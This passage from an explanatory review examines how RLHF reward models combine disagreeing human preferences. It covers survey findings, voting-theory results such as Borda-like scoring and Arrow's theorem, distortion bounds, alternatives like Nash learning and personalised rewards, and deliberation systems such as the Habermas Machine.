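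*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what the same 1,500 PRISM participants wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But people meant different things by truth. Some wanted the consensus of experts or reliable sources, some wanted all sides of a question, and others wanted facts that were unpopular or politically incorrect.

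Some people made opposite requests. Of the 15% who mentioned whether a model should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not, with the rest mixed or unclear. Of the 11% who mentioned limits on what a model may say, 65% wanted them and 23% objected. Many people also attached conditions, such as avoiding a behaviour unless the user asks for it, which a choice between two answers does not record.

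These percentages depend on how the researchers interpreted short answers, which averaged 40 words. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, and the two coders agreed only moderately. The answers also reflect whatever came to mind first, so someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that a single reward model is unlikely to capture such varied wishes, but they did not train or test one.

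They also checked 50 PRISM conversations for factual errors. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the participant had picked the answer with the most mistakes. A person can want the truth and still reward an error, so their choice is not always good evidence of their values. In another conversation, a participant dismissed accurate answers about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda. That disagreement was about facts, but more careful reading would not have settled it.

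### When the candidate answers are too alike

Recruiting a wider range of annotators does not help if every answer they see reflects the same outlook. When a user writes to a chatbot about a bereavement, one annotator may prefer a reply that draws on faith and another a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, their choices cannot reveal that difference.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. Researchers had prepared two answers that reflected opposite values and one that was balanced. The fourth was a Llama model's ordinary answer.

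The researchers used the choices to place each person on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing self-expression. People in every country varied widely. The ordinary English answers of 21 leading models fell almost entirely in the secular and self-expressive corner, which contained only 41% of the people. Because the prepared answers were designed to bring out differences in values, people may disagree less about ordinary answers.

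The models' candidate answers varied too little for collecting preferences. When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. Making the model's word choices more random did not reliably help. Asking for four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%.

This also affected training. The researchers took PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o choose the answers that best expressed a given value, so they knew what preference the labels contained. They trained Llama models on these choices. With ordinary candidate answers, the trained models expressed the value barely more than before, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With deliberately varied answers from a single model, the trained models won about 70% to 90% of comparisons with the originals. None of the training methods used a separately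 trained reward model, but a reward model would have learned from the same uninformative pairs.

The researchers used varied answers to build a new dataset called Community Alignment, and compared it with Anthropic's 2022 dataset and PRISM.

| | Anthropic, 2022 | PRISM | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
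| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Prompts with at least 10 annotators | None | None | 2,582 |

Having many annotators judge the same prompt can show how a group divides, and collecting many judgements from each annotator helps separate their steady preferences from occasional slips. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices. They earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education, far more than PRISM's £9.

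The finding about similar answers also affects how to interpret older agreement rates. InstructGPT's annotators agreed about 73% of the time on answers that mostly came from closely related models. They might have agreed less often if the answers had differed more in outlook, or more often if one answer had been plainly better.

### Where most people agree

Many chatbot requests have better and worse answers that most people can tell apart. A recipe that leaves out an ingredient, for example, is worse for everyone. The evidence for this is strongest where the answers differ greatly in quality. Screened and unscreened annotators made similar judgments when comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3. PRISM's participants broadly agreed that accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter. Annotators did not dispute 61% of the MultiPref pairs and 76% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, although some of those were ties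 or slight preferences.

In the survey of five countries, people's positions on values clustered around the balanced answers, so a balanced reply would probably suit many of them. But in every country, each combination of values had a substantial minority who clearly leaned towards it.

Agreement is lower when the answers are close in quality. In the summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues found that the best annotators agreed with researchers about 85% of the time on the easiest pairs, while the weakest agreed only about 65% of the time on the hardest. As models make fewer obvious errors, annotators will probably compare two competent answers more often, and differences in length, tone and values will decide more of their choices.

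Developers can handle some of these differences without deciding who is right. If one user likes short answers and another likes long ones, a setting can satisfy both. A setting works less well when people disagree about whether a model should help with a dangerous request, because the model's response also affects people who don't use it.

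## How one reward model combines people who disagree

A standard reward model gives an answer the same score regardless of who will read it. When annotators disagree, training still has to put the answers in one order. Developers seldom choose a rule for this, so the loss function determines the rule by default.

### Why the scores follow average win rates

Suppose annotators compare every pair of answers to a prompt equally often, and p(a, b) is the share who prefer a to b. Training has finished when no small change to a score would reduce the loss any further. For answer a, that happens when

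sum over every rival b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over every rival b of p(a, b)

The left side adds up the model's predicted chances that answer a beats each rival, and the right side adds up how often it actually does. Dividing each side by the number of rivals gives a's average win rate against its rivals, which voting theorists call the Borda score. The fitted model therefore predicts every answer's average win rate correctly, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.

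The scores must then have the same order as the average win rates. If answer *a* scores higher than answer *b*, the model predicts that *a* is more likely than *b* to beat any third answer, and more likely than not to beat *b*. So *a* has a higher predicted average win rate than *b*, and because the predicted rates equal the real ones, it also has a higher real average win rate. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for any mix of preferences, assuming unlimited data and scores that can take any value.

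This can produce a surprising winner. Suppose that of 100 people ranking three answers, 55 rank them A, B, C, 40 rank them B, C, A, and five rank them C, B, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0.89 |
| B | 45% | – | 95% | 70% | 1.33 |
| C | 45% | 5% | – | 25% | 0 |

A is the majority winner, meaning that more than half the group prefers it to each of the other options. But the reward model ranks B first because B beats C by such a wide margin. It predicts that A beats B only 39% of the time, but the true figure is 55%. More labels would not help, since the model already has the exact percentages. Its three scores have only two independent gaps between them, too few to fit these three win rates.

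Without C, the gap between A and B would be log(55/45), or 0.20 in A's favour, although nobody has changed their mind about either answer. A also comes first if annotators compare A with B more than four times as often as they compare each of the other pairs. Near-copies can change the result too. If the only answers are A, B and a slightly worse version of B, A still wins 55% of its comparisons, but B wins 72.5% because everyone prefers it to its copy. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this weakness to copies, along with failure to follow majority preferences, among the known voting-rule faults that reward training can inherit. Copies are a practical concern because language models often write several similar answers to the same prompt.

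*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) confirms that training can contradict the majority even when annotators compare every pair equally often. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF follows the majority when each pair has only one evaluator. The two results are compatible because a majority of one evaluator is just that person's choice. If a different person, picked at random, labelled each pair in the example, B would still be the more likely winner, winning both of its comparisons about 43% of the time, compared with about 30% for A.

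### What "the group's preference" can mean

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) treats it as a fault when the option with the highest average win rate is not the one most people prefer. In its example, two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Red has the highest average win rate, although three of the five people prefer blue.

There is a reasonable case for B in the larger example, however, because nobody ranks it last, while 45 people rank A last. Suppose that each person gets a benefit of 1 from their favourite answer and 0 from their least favourite, and that the five people who like C best get 0.5 from B. If the 55 supporters of A get 0.9 from B, the average benefit is 0.92 from B and 0.55 from A. If they get only 0.1 from B, its average falls to 0.48. B is the better choice whenever A's supporters get more than about 0.23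 from it. The rankings are the same in every case, so if people always pick the answer they prefer, comparisons alone cannot show which answer has the higher average benefit.

The group's preference could therefore be the majority winner, the answer with the highest average win rate, or the answer with the highest average benefit. Tong and colleagues' claim that individual preferences cannot reflect those of a community is hard to test until someone specifies which of these counts as the community's preference.

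Much of the theoretical work uses average benefit. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) justifies this with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi assumed that each person chooses consistently among gambles, and so does the group. He also assumed that the group treats its members alike and is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Under these assumptions, the group must rank options by the sum of its members' utilities, which are numbers for how much each person values an outcome. The sum makes sense only if a utility of 0.9 means the same for one person as for another, and there is no agreed way to check this for chatbot answers.

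### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues call the underlying problem hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but that the reward model does not receive as input. The annotator's identity is usually hidden context. The instructions can be too, if a developer merges labels from people who judged by different criteria.

They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. The company asks customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read something else, so training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. If 80% of customers each lost 0.1 by reading an irrelevant paragraph and 20% each gained 1 by learning how to pay for college, including the paragraph would raise the average benefit by 0.12, but responses that included it would lose 80%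 of the comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's average win rate equals its percentile in each person's ranking of the possible answers, averaged over people. A student who cannot afford college without the grant can therefore move the paragraph only from the bottom of one ranking to the top, and someone with a mild preference can move it just as far. The researchers add that giving extreme preferences their full weight is also risky, because a few people with very strong views could then decide the result.

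The problem disappears if the differences between individuals are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, because the reward model then ranks answers by average utility. This assumption is plausible for careless slips but much less so when one answer is bland and another divides people sharply.

People can also gain by misreporting what they prefer. In the example with 100 people, A's 55 supporters actually prefer B to C. If more than 30 of them claimed to prefer C, B's average win rate would fall below 55% and A would win. An annotator would need some idea of how others were voting to do this deliberately, and that is more likely in an organised campaign than in ordinary paid work.

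### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Sometimes a group has no majority winner. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Every answer has an average win rate of 50%, so a reward model gives all three the same score and predicts an even split on pairs where people split 67 to 33.

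*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a group without a majority winner must have a cycle, but a group with a cycle can still have a majority winner. For example, one answer may beat all the others while three worse ones beat each other in a circle. That cycle would do little harm to a policy that always gave the winning answer.

How often cycles occur in real preference data is uncertain. If people rank three answers at random, the chance of a cycle levels off at about 9% as the number of people grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* summarises work by Liu and others as showing that a cycle becomes almost certain as the pool of annotators grows, which therefore cannot be true in general. With random rankings, a cycle does become almost certain as the number of answers grows, but random rankings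 are a poor model of annotators who agree about most plainly bad answers.

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet all of three requirements for every possible set of individual rankings. First, if everyone prefers a to b, the group ranking must place a above b. Second, the group's order of a and b must depend only on how individuals order those two. Third, no one person may decide every result.

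*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to RLHF. The theorem shows that any rule for combining people's rankings breaks at least one requirement for some set of rankings. This does not mean that every way of training on a group's preferences must serve the group badly. Ranking by average win rate breaks the requirement about other options, because removing C changed the order of A and B, but that is not always a defect. Forty people placed C between B and A, which suggests but does not prove that they see a large difference between B and A.

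Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule receives only rankings and must return a ranking, so it doesn't apply to adding up utilities measured on a common scale. A language model doesn't need one ranking for everybody, because it can vary its answers at random or give different answers to different users. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) examines how differences between voting and RLHF affect how to interpret such results. One difference is that voters choose from a short list, while a reward model must score answers that no annotator has seen.

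Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, uses Arrow's theorem to argue against a single reward, but concedes that the theorem's formal conditions do not transfer directly. She draws the weaker conclusion that no way of combining different preferences is neutral about values. The example with A, B and C supports that weaker conclusion, because choosing between A and B means deciding whether a narrow majority should outweigh strong objections.

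### How much benefit the comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the possible harm in terms of average utility. They give each user a utility u between 0 and 1 for every answer, and assume that each user chooses by a personal version of the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(user prefers a to b) = σ(β × (u(a) − u(b)))

Here β measures how reliably people choose what benefits them, and is unrelated to the KL penalty weight, also written β. At β = 5, a user who gets a utility of 1 from one answer and 0 from the other picks the better one 99.3% of the time. If the difference is only 0.1, the user picks the better one 62% of the time. Unlike rankings, how often people choose each answer therefore gives some information about how much they care.

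A method's distortion is the average utility of the best available policy divided by the average utility that the method delivers, for the population where this ratio is worst. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. This is about 2.5 at β = 5, so even the best method can guarantee only about 40% of the achievable benefit. Unlimited data would not lower the bound.

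The proof uses a population whose comparisons give no information about which answer is best. At β = 5, suppose about 20% of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from any other. The other 80% get 0 from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the rest. When people compare the special answer with another one, the minority almost always picks it. The majority picks it 38% of the time, because choices are partly random. Overall, the special answer is chosen 50% of the time. The other answers also split evenly against each other, so a developer can only guess which answer is special. Its average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

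The loss occurs because the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. The minority has ten times as much at stake as the majority, but its choices are only about four times as far from an even split. Comparisons therefore understate the minority's relative stake by a factor of about 2.5.

RLHF has a worse guarantee. Gölz and colleagues show that without a KL penalty to hold the policy near its starting point, RLHF's distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the bound above. At β = 5, their formulas give a range of about 3.5 to 6.4.

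The distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β when there is a limit on how far the policy may move from the starting model. In the example behind this result, nearly all comparisons involve an answer c that the starting model almost never writes, so the policy has to choose between a and b. Most people get a little from a and nothing from b, but a tiny minority gets a great deal from b. That minority gives b the better record against c, so b gets the higher reward. On average, a is about three times as good as b at β = 5 and about 220 times as good at β = 10. If the developer also chooses which answers to pair in a suitably uneven way, the distortion has no upper limit.

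In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues attribute the exponential growth in distortion to the mismatch between the answers that people compared and the answers that the starting model tends to write. They studied a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards and found that, in a representative case, distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B, where B is a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between answers' probabilities in the comparison data and under the starting model. When these probabilities match, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. They write in their summary that RLHF does not "usually break down simply because users have diverse preferences". The result gives developers another reason to collect comparisons of their current model's answers, and more cause for concern if they reuse public data about other models'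 answers.

These bounds are worst cases, so they do not show how much benefit is lost on typical data. The population behind the 2.5 bound divides evenly on every pair, whereas InstructGPT's annotators agreed about 73% of the time. The bounds also depend heavily on β, which nobody has measured for a population of chatbot users. Gölz and colleagues suggest a value of about 4.6, which assumes that people choose their least preferred answer over their favourite 1% of the time.

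*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) reports one of the few measurements of distortion. Brodkey and colleagues treated 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities, simulated one comparison per person, and applied Nash learning, an alternative to RLHF, to the results. Across six overlapping groups, such as people with children, the distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.28. The simulated people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, so the theoretical bound was infinite.

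But a bad result was unlikely with the coffee data, because even serving the four coffees at random gave a distortion of only 1.12 in the worst-served group. The researchers also kept every policy, including the ideal policy they used as a benchmark, fairly close to random serving. They did not test standard RLHF.

### What anonymous labels cannot reveal

A reward model usually learns from labels that don't record who gave them, which loses information even when the labels cover every pair. In the first example, 55 people ranked the answers A, B, C, 40 ranked them B, C, A, and five ranked them C, B, A. Now suppose that 50 rank them A, B, C, five rank them A, C, B, and 45 rank them B, C, A. Five people in the first group ranked C first and nobody in the second does, but both groups split the same way on every pair, so no analysis of anonymous comparisons could distinguish them.

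An even split on a single pair, like a low agreement rate, may come from lasting differences between people or from random choice. It may also come from people who wanted to say "neither" but had to pick one because the website required it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average preference. Even a 55–45 split is compatible both with no lasting disagreement and with almost the maximum possible.

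Asking the same person twice separates lasting disagreement from random choice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula is

lasting disagreement = 2 × (disagreement between different people − disagreement of people with themselves)

If two people picked at random disagree 50% of the time, and a person asked again changes their answer 10% of the time, lasting disagreement is 0.8. If people instead change their own answers 50% of the time, it is 0. The formula assumes that only a person's steady preferences link their first and second choices. An annotator who remembers the first answer and repeats it would make the disagreement look more lasting than it is. Letting annotators decline to choose shows how many have no preference for either answer. Saravanan and colleagues tested these methods only on artificial data.

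Having the same person compare different pairs also helps. Suppose each person in the population that produced the 2.5 bound compares the special answer with two different rivals. If each choice depends only on that person's own utilities, about 31% will pick the special answer both times, whereas 25% would do so if everyone were guessing. This difference makes the special answer detectable, but only if the training method uses the fact that both choices came from one person. Gölz and colleagues prove that standard RLHF and Nash learning have the same lower bound on distortion however many comparisons each person makes.

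Under stronger assumptions, anonymous data can be enough to recover the preferences of different types of people. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied populations with exactly two types, each choosing by its own Bradley-Terry model. With at least five items, the exact win rates nearly always determine both types' scores and the size of each type. Four items give only six win rates for seven unknowns, while five give ten win rates for nine unknowns. But a developer has only estimates of the win rates, and rarely has grounds for assuming that users come in exactly two types.

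### Ways to keep more of the disagreement

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to a single score, and these methods need different data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that personalisation, Nash learning and *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) make the rule for combining preferences more explicit, but that some of this work is not yet settled practice.

| Method | What it does | Data needed |
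| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash learning | Finds a mix of answers that no other mix beats | Anonymous comparisons that cover the relevant pairs |
| Distributional rewards | Gives each answer a range of possible scores | Anonymous comparisons |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Improves results for the worst-served group | Group labels or several comparisons per person, and scores on a common scale |
| Group-conditioned policy | Varies its answers according to the user's groups | One comparison per person, and group membership in both training and use |
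| Personalised rewards | Scores answers separately for each user | Several comparisons, or other history, from each user |

Nash learning replaces the scores with a model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. It then looks for a policy that no other policy would beat on average. Both policies must stay within the same distance of the starting model. In the example with 100 people, this policy always gives A if the limit allows it to move that far. In the cycle, it gives each answer a third of the time. Voting theorists call this rule maximal lotteries. Adding a slightly worse copy of B would not change the result, because beating the copy does not help B against A.

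Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee, about β/2, whatever the limit on the policy and however the developer samples the pairs. An ordinary reward model can still do better in some cases. If A's supporters value B at 0.9, for example, Nash learning chooses A, with an average benefit of 0.55, while an ordinary reward model chooses B, with an average benefit of 0.92. Nash learning also gives every user the same mix of answers, so a minority with steady preferences gains nothing when a majority winner exists.

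The distributional reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicts a range of scores for each answer. One version predicts an average m and a spread s, and trains on

loss = −log Φ((m(chosen) − m(rejected)) / √(s(chosen)² + s(rejected)²))

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a bell curve. An answer with a wide spread has win rates closer to 50% against strong and weak rivals alike, and the model can learn the spread from this pattern. It cannot learn why the spread exists, since anonymous labels do not distinguish lasting disagreement from random choice.

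"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" compares reward models trained on Anthropic's 2022 dataset, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The models were tested on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A standard reward model trained on all the labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A distributional model, which predicts a range of scores for each answer, did so 32% of the time when it ranked answers by their average scores. When it ranked them by a pessimistic score near the bottom of each range, this fell to 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, two points below the standard model's.

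The experiment dealt with a known conflict between two sets of instructions, so it does not show that the method would find differences in people's values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried to find disputed pairs in MultiPref with a reward model that predicted a spread, but it was far from reliable. A pessimistic score also penalises any answer that divides people, which may be sensible for dangerous requests but could make a model bland on questions of taste.

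*MaxMin-RLHF* proves an impossibility result for a single reward trained on diverse preferences. It instead proposes learning a separate reward for each group and training the policy to raise the lowest one. This protects minorities, but it can give a group of five people as much influence as a group of 55. It also requires comparing rewards between groups, although only the differences between scores within a group are meaningful. Adding 10 to every score for one group could therefore change which group seemed worst off. The developer has to choose a common scale, which affects whom the policy serves. The paper tested the method on GPT-2, a small early model, and on the 7-billion-parameter Tulu2.

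Brodkey and colleagues instead vary the answers by group. Their method keeps a mix of answers for each group and combines the mixes for a user who belongs to several. In theory, it gives every group the best guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer and the policy is allowed to give it, the distortion for that group approaches 1.

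On the coffee ratings, this method reduced the average distortion in the worst-served group from 1.28 to 1.08. Nash learning had raised the average benefit for the whole population but lowered it for several subgroups. The researchers chose the six groups partly from a reserved sample of the ratings, so a developer with less informative groups might gain less. In a similar experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 kinds of reader and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The distortion fell from 1.36 to 1.07.

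The formal guarantee needs far more data than these experiments had. With four answers and six groups, the formula allows an error of about 2.1 for a group that makes up a fifth of the population, after 3,000 comparisons and at 95% confidence. The quantity it bounds cannot exceed 1. Reducing the allowed error to 0.1 would take almost a million comparisons on a single prompt. The experiments suggest that the method works with much less data, but the theorem does not explain why.

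### The case for personal rewards

Gârbacea goes further in an argument for personalisation published in June 2026. If 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, a model trained on the combined labels will favour directness, and 40% of users will get a style they don't like. The problem grows with the number of such choices. If people also divide 60–40 on formality and on length, independently each time, a model that follows the majority on all three will fully match the preferences of only about 22% of users.

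Theory supports learning from individuals. If one person compared the same answers many times, the consistency of their choices would show how strongly they preferred one answer to another. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model could then recover that person's utilities, up to an arbitrary additive constant, and distortion would fall to 1. But no user will compare the same answers many times. A new user has made no comparisons at all, and even distinguishing among eight equally likely combinations of style takes at least three error-free comparisons.

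Gârbacea describes several ways to share information between users. A developer can represent each user as a point in a space where people with similar tastes are close together, train a small set of extra weights for each user, or split the reward into a universal part and a personal part. The developer can also put a description of the user's preferences in the model's prompt, which requires no retraining. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* also shares information, by using the same reward functions for different users, so a new user has to make only enough choices to set the weights on those functions.

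Gârbacea's main numerical evidence is that personalised models do 15% to 30% better than ordinary ones on LaMP, a benchmark whose tasks include predicting someone's rating of a product or a journalist's headline from that person's earlier work. These results show that a person's history helps a model to imitate them, but not that a personal reward model trained on comparisons would give users better answers.

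She also claims that personalisation helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. That is reasonable for matters of style, but personal rewards have the same limit as user settings when an answer affects other people, or when people care about what a model tells others. A parent, for example, may object to what a chatbot tells other people's children. The economist Amartya Sen's theorem about such conflicts shows that no rule that works for every set of preferences can both let at least two people each decide a matter of their own and always respect unanimous preferences. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* also applies this theorem to RLHF.

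Gârbacea accepts that personalisation could confine people to views they already hold, keep their values from changing or make them easier to manipulate. She proposes "bounded personalization", in which every user gets the same safety limits and the model adapts only within them. This would remove many disagreements about style from the shared reward. People would still disagree about where the limits should be, and a developer would still need a way to combine their views.

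## Asking a group to reach agreement

Suppose 100 people choose between two chatbot answers about lowering the voting age. Sixty pick the answer that argues for it, and 40 pick the one that argues against it. Their choices can't show whether all 100 would accept an answer that gives the best case for each side, because nobody offered them one. The choices also don't show whether the 60 want the chatbot to argue their side to everyone who asks.

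A person can like an answer and still think it would be a poor default for everyone. John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up utilities, distinguished people's own preferences from what they would choose impartially for society. An annotator who picks the better of two answers usually reports a personal preference, or a guess at what a stranger would prefer. Discussion can also change what people want, so choices recorded beforehand may be out of date afterward.

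Several teams have tried to find out what groups would agree on. Two systems from Google DeepMind write statements for small groups to endorse, while Anthropic and OpenAI have used public input to revise the rules for their models.

### Writing statements for a small group

For *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues recruited 3,211 people in the UK and sorted them into 746 groups, typically of four or five. Each group got questions about public policy, such as whether to lower speed limits, and members wrote short opinions on their own. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, then generated 16 candidate statements of the group's view from the question and the opinions.

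A reward model predicted how much each member would agree with a statement, given the question and that member's written opinion. To train it, the team had participants rate six statements on a seven-point scale and turned each person's ratings into up to 15 pairwise comparisons.

The last step was to combine the predictions with a welfare function, a formula that turns several people's scores into one score for the group:

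W = [(1/n) × the sum of uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ is the predicted agreement of person i, n is the number of people, and α sets how much extra weight the least satisfied people get. The formula gives the average at α = 0 and approaches the lowest individual score as α grows. At α = 1, where the formula would divide by zero, the team used the geometric mean. Suppose a group of four has predicted ratings of 6, 6, 6 and 2 for statement X, and 5, 5, 5 and 4 for statement Y.

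| Rule | Score for X | Score for Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average (α = 0) | 5.00 | 4.75 |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 4.56 | 4.73 |
| Lowest score (α = ∞) | 2.00 | 4.00 |

The average favours X, which three people like and one rejects. The other two rules favour Y.

In the main tests, Bakker and colleagues used the average. More than 70% of the time, groups preferred the resulting statements to those the same language model produced from a prompt alone. The system also beat a version without the reward model and the welfare function, though by less. Groups initially disagreed on about half the questions, and in 41% of those cases at least one of the system's statements got some degree of agreement from every member.

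Participants preferred their favourite statement from the system to their favourite opinion written by another group member 65% of the time, or about 60% on topics that the training questions had not covered. This was a fairly easy test for the system, because members had written their own views and were not looking for common ground.

Bakker and colleagues tested whether the system was using the group's opinions or just writing sensible paragraphs that would please anyone. They generated some statements from only three or four of a group's five opinions, without telling the participants. People whose opinions were left out rated their agreement 0.47 points lower on the seven-point scale than those whose opinions were included, but their ratings of quality hardly differed. The statements therefore depended on what members had written. But a gap of less than half a point suggests that much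 of their appeal was general, or that the missing opinions often resembled the others.

Changing the welfare function did not reliably change the average rating or the lowest one. The researchers note that statements chosen by the average already pleased the strongest dissenters more than the alternatives did. Sixteen drafts from one model may also be too similar for the rule to matter much.

### The Habermas Machine

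In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed the method into a system called the Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, usually in groups of five. Each group discussed three questions in about an hour, and members never spoke to each other directly.

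Participants had five minutes to write an opinion and wrote 65 words on average. The system generated 16 candidate statements, and a reward model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule that always chooses the statement a majority prefers to each of the others, if there is one. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the method in effect ignores the narrowest majority. Adding near-copies of a statement does not split its vote.

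The program repeated this process to produce several statements. Group members ranked them, and the same voting rule determined the winner. Each member then wrote a private critique of the winning statement, the program produced revised versions, and the group ranked those. Finally, members chose between the original winner and the winning revision.

Participants in three sets of groups, totaling 1,692 people, preferred the revised statement between 64% and 68% of the time. To check whether they liked it better only because they had put more work into it, the team ran a separate test in which everyone wrote critiques but the system used them for only some of the new statements. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques above those that did not.

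To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and trained one member of each group as a mediator to write group statements. Mediators received a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words, compared with 105 for the mediators', but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after a statistical adjustment for length. The mediators were not professionals, and this test had no round of critiques.

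According to the paper's summary, outside judges also rated the machine's statements as fairer, but the detailed results give less support for this. The judges found the statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The process also left groups less divided. The team measured agreement by subtracting the smaller share from the larger, so a group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60 points. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is about the same as one person in 25 changing sides. Participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds and had not changed in 60%.

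Reading and rating other members' opinions, without any group statement, did not reduce division among 372 people. Groups did show a similar shift when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the improvement may come from mediation in general. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports that discussion also brought the most extreme members of each group closer together in all three of its conditions, with the largest effect when participants had prepared by reflecting with an AI.

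Tessler and colleagues used a numerical representation of each text's meaning to estimate how much weight the statements gave to minority opinions. On average, 29% of a divided group held the minority position, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. But people's own views tended to move toward the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

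Most participants came from an online recruitment site, but the team got similar results when it repeated the procedure with 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, income and region. Opinion also shifted in the same direction across groups on some questions. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change.

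None of the 2026 papers discussed here repeats the Habermas Machine experiment with new participants. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses its implications without adding an experiment, and other researchers have reanalysed its data. The review *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes all 5,734 participants as a representative sample, but only the group of 200 was representative.

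### Individual judgements, combined differently

Participants in both DeepMind studies reported how far they personally agreed with each statement, not what their group should accept. Both teams converted these reports into pairwise comparisons to train their reward models, and the Habermas Machine's reward model even used the Bradley-Terry formula. The success of these systems suggests that relying on individual judgements is not the whole problem.

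The difference lies partly in how they combine the judgements. Unlike a standard reward model, the one in each DeepMind system takes each member's opinion as input, so it can give the same statement a different score for each of the five members. A rule that the researchers chose explicitly then combines these scores into a group decision. Tessler and colleagues write in their 2026 essay that this simulated election contributed more than any other part of the Habermas Machine to how strongly groups endorsed its statements.

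Tong and colleagues therefore overstate the limits of individual preferences when they claim that RLHF cannot reflect a community through those preferences alone, at least if a community's preference means a statement that its members would broadly endorse. But the systems had resources that a developer with only an anonymous file of chosen and rejected answers lacks. Participants gave reasons in their written opinions and explained in their critiques what was wrong with a draft, and the language model could write a statement that nobody had proposed.

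In two-thirds of rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. This suggests that the process produced positions people had not thought of themselves, although some may simply have preferred a polished statement to a paragraph they had written in five minutes.

The experiments don't show how people's answers would change if a developer asked them to judge on behalf of a group. Finding out would require asking similar people to judge the same statements both for themselves and on behalf of a group.

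### A constitution from public votes

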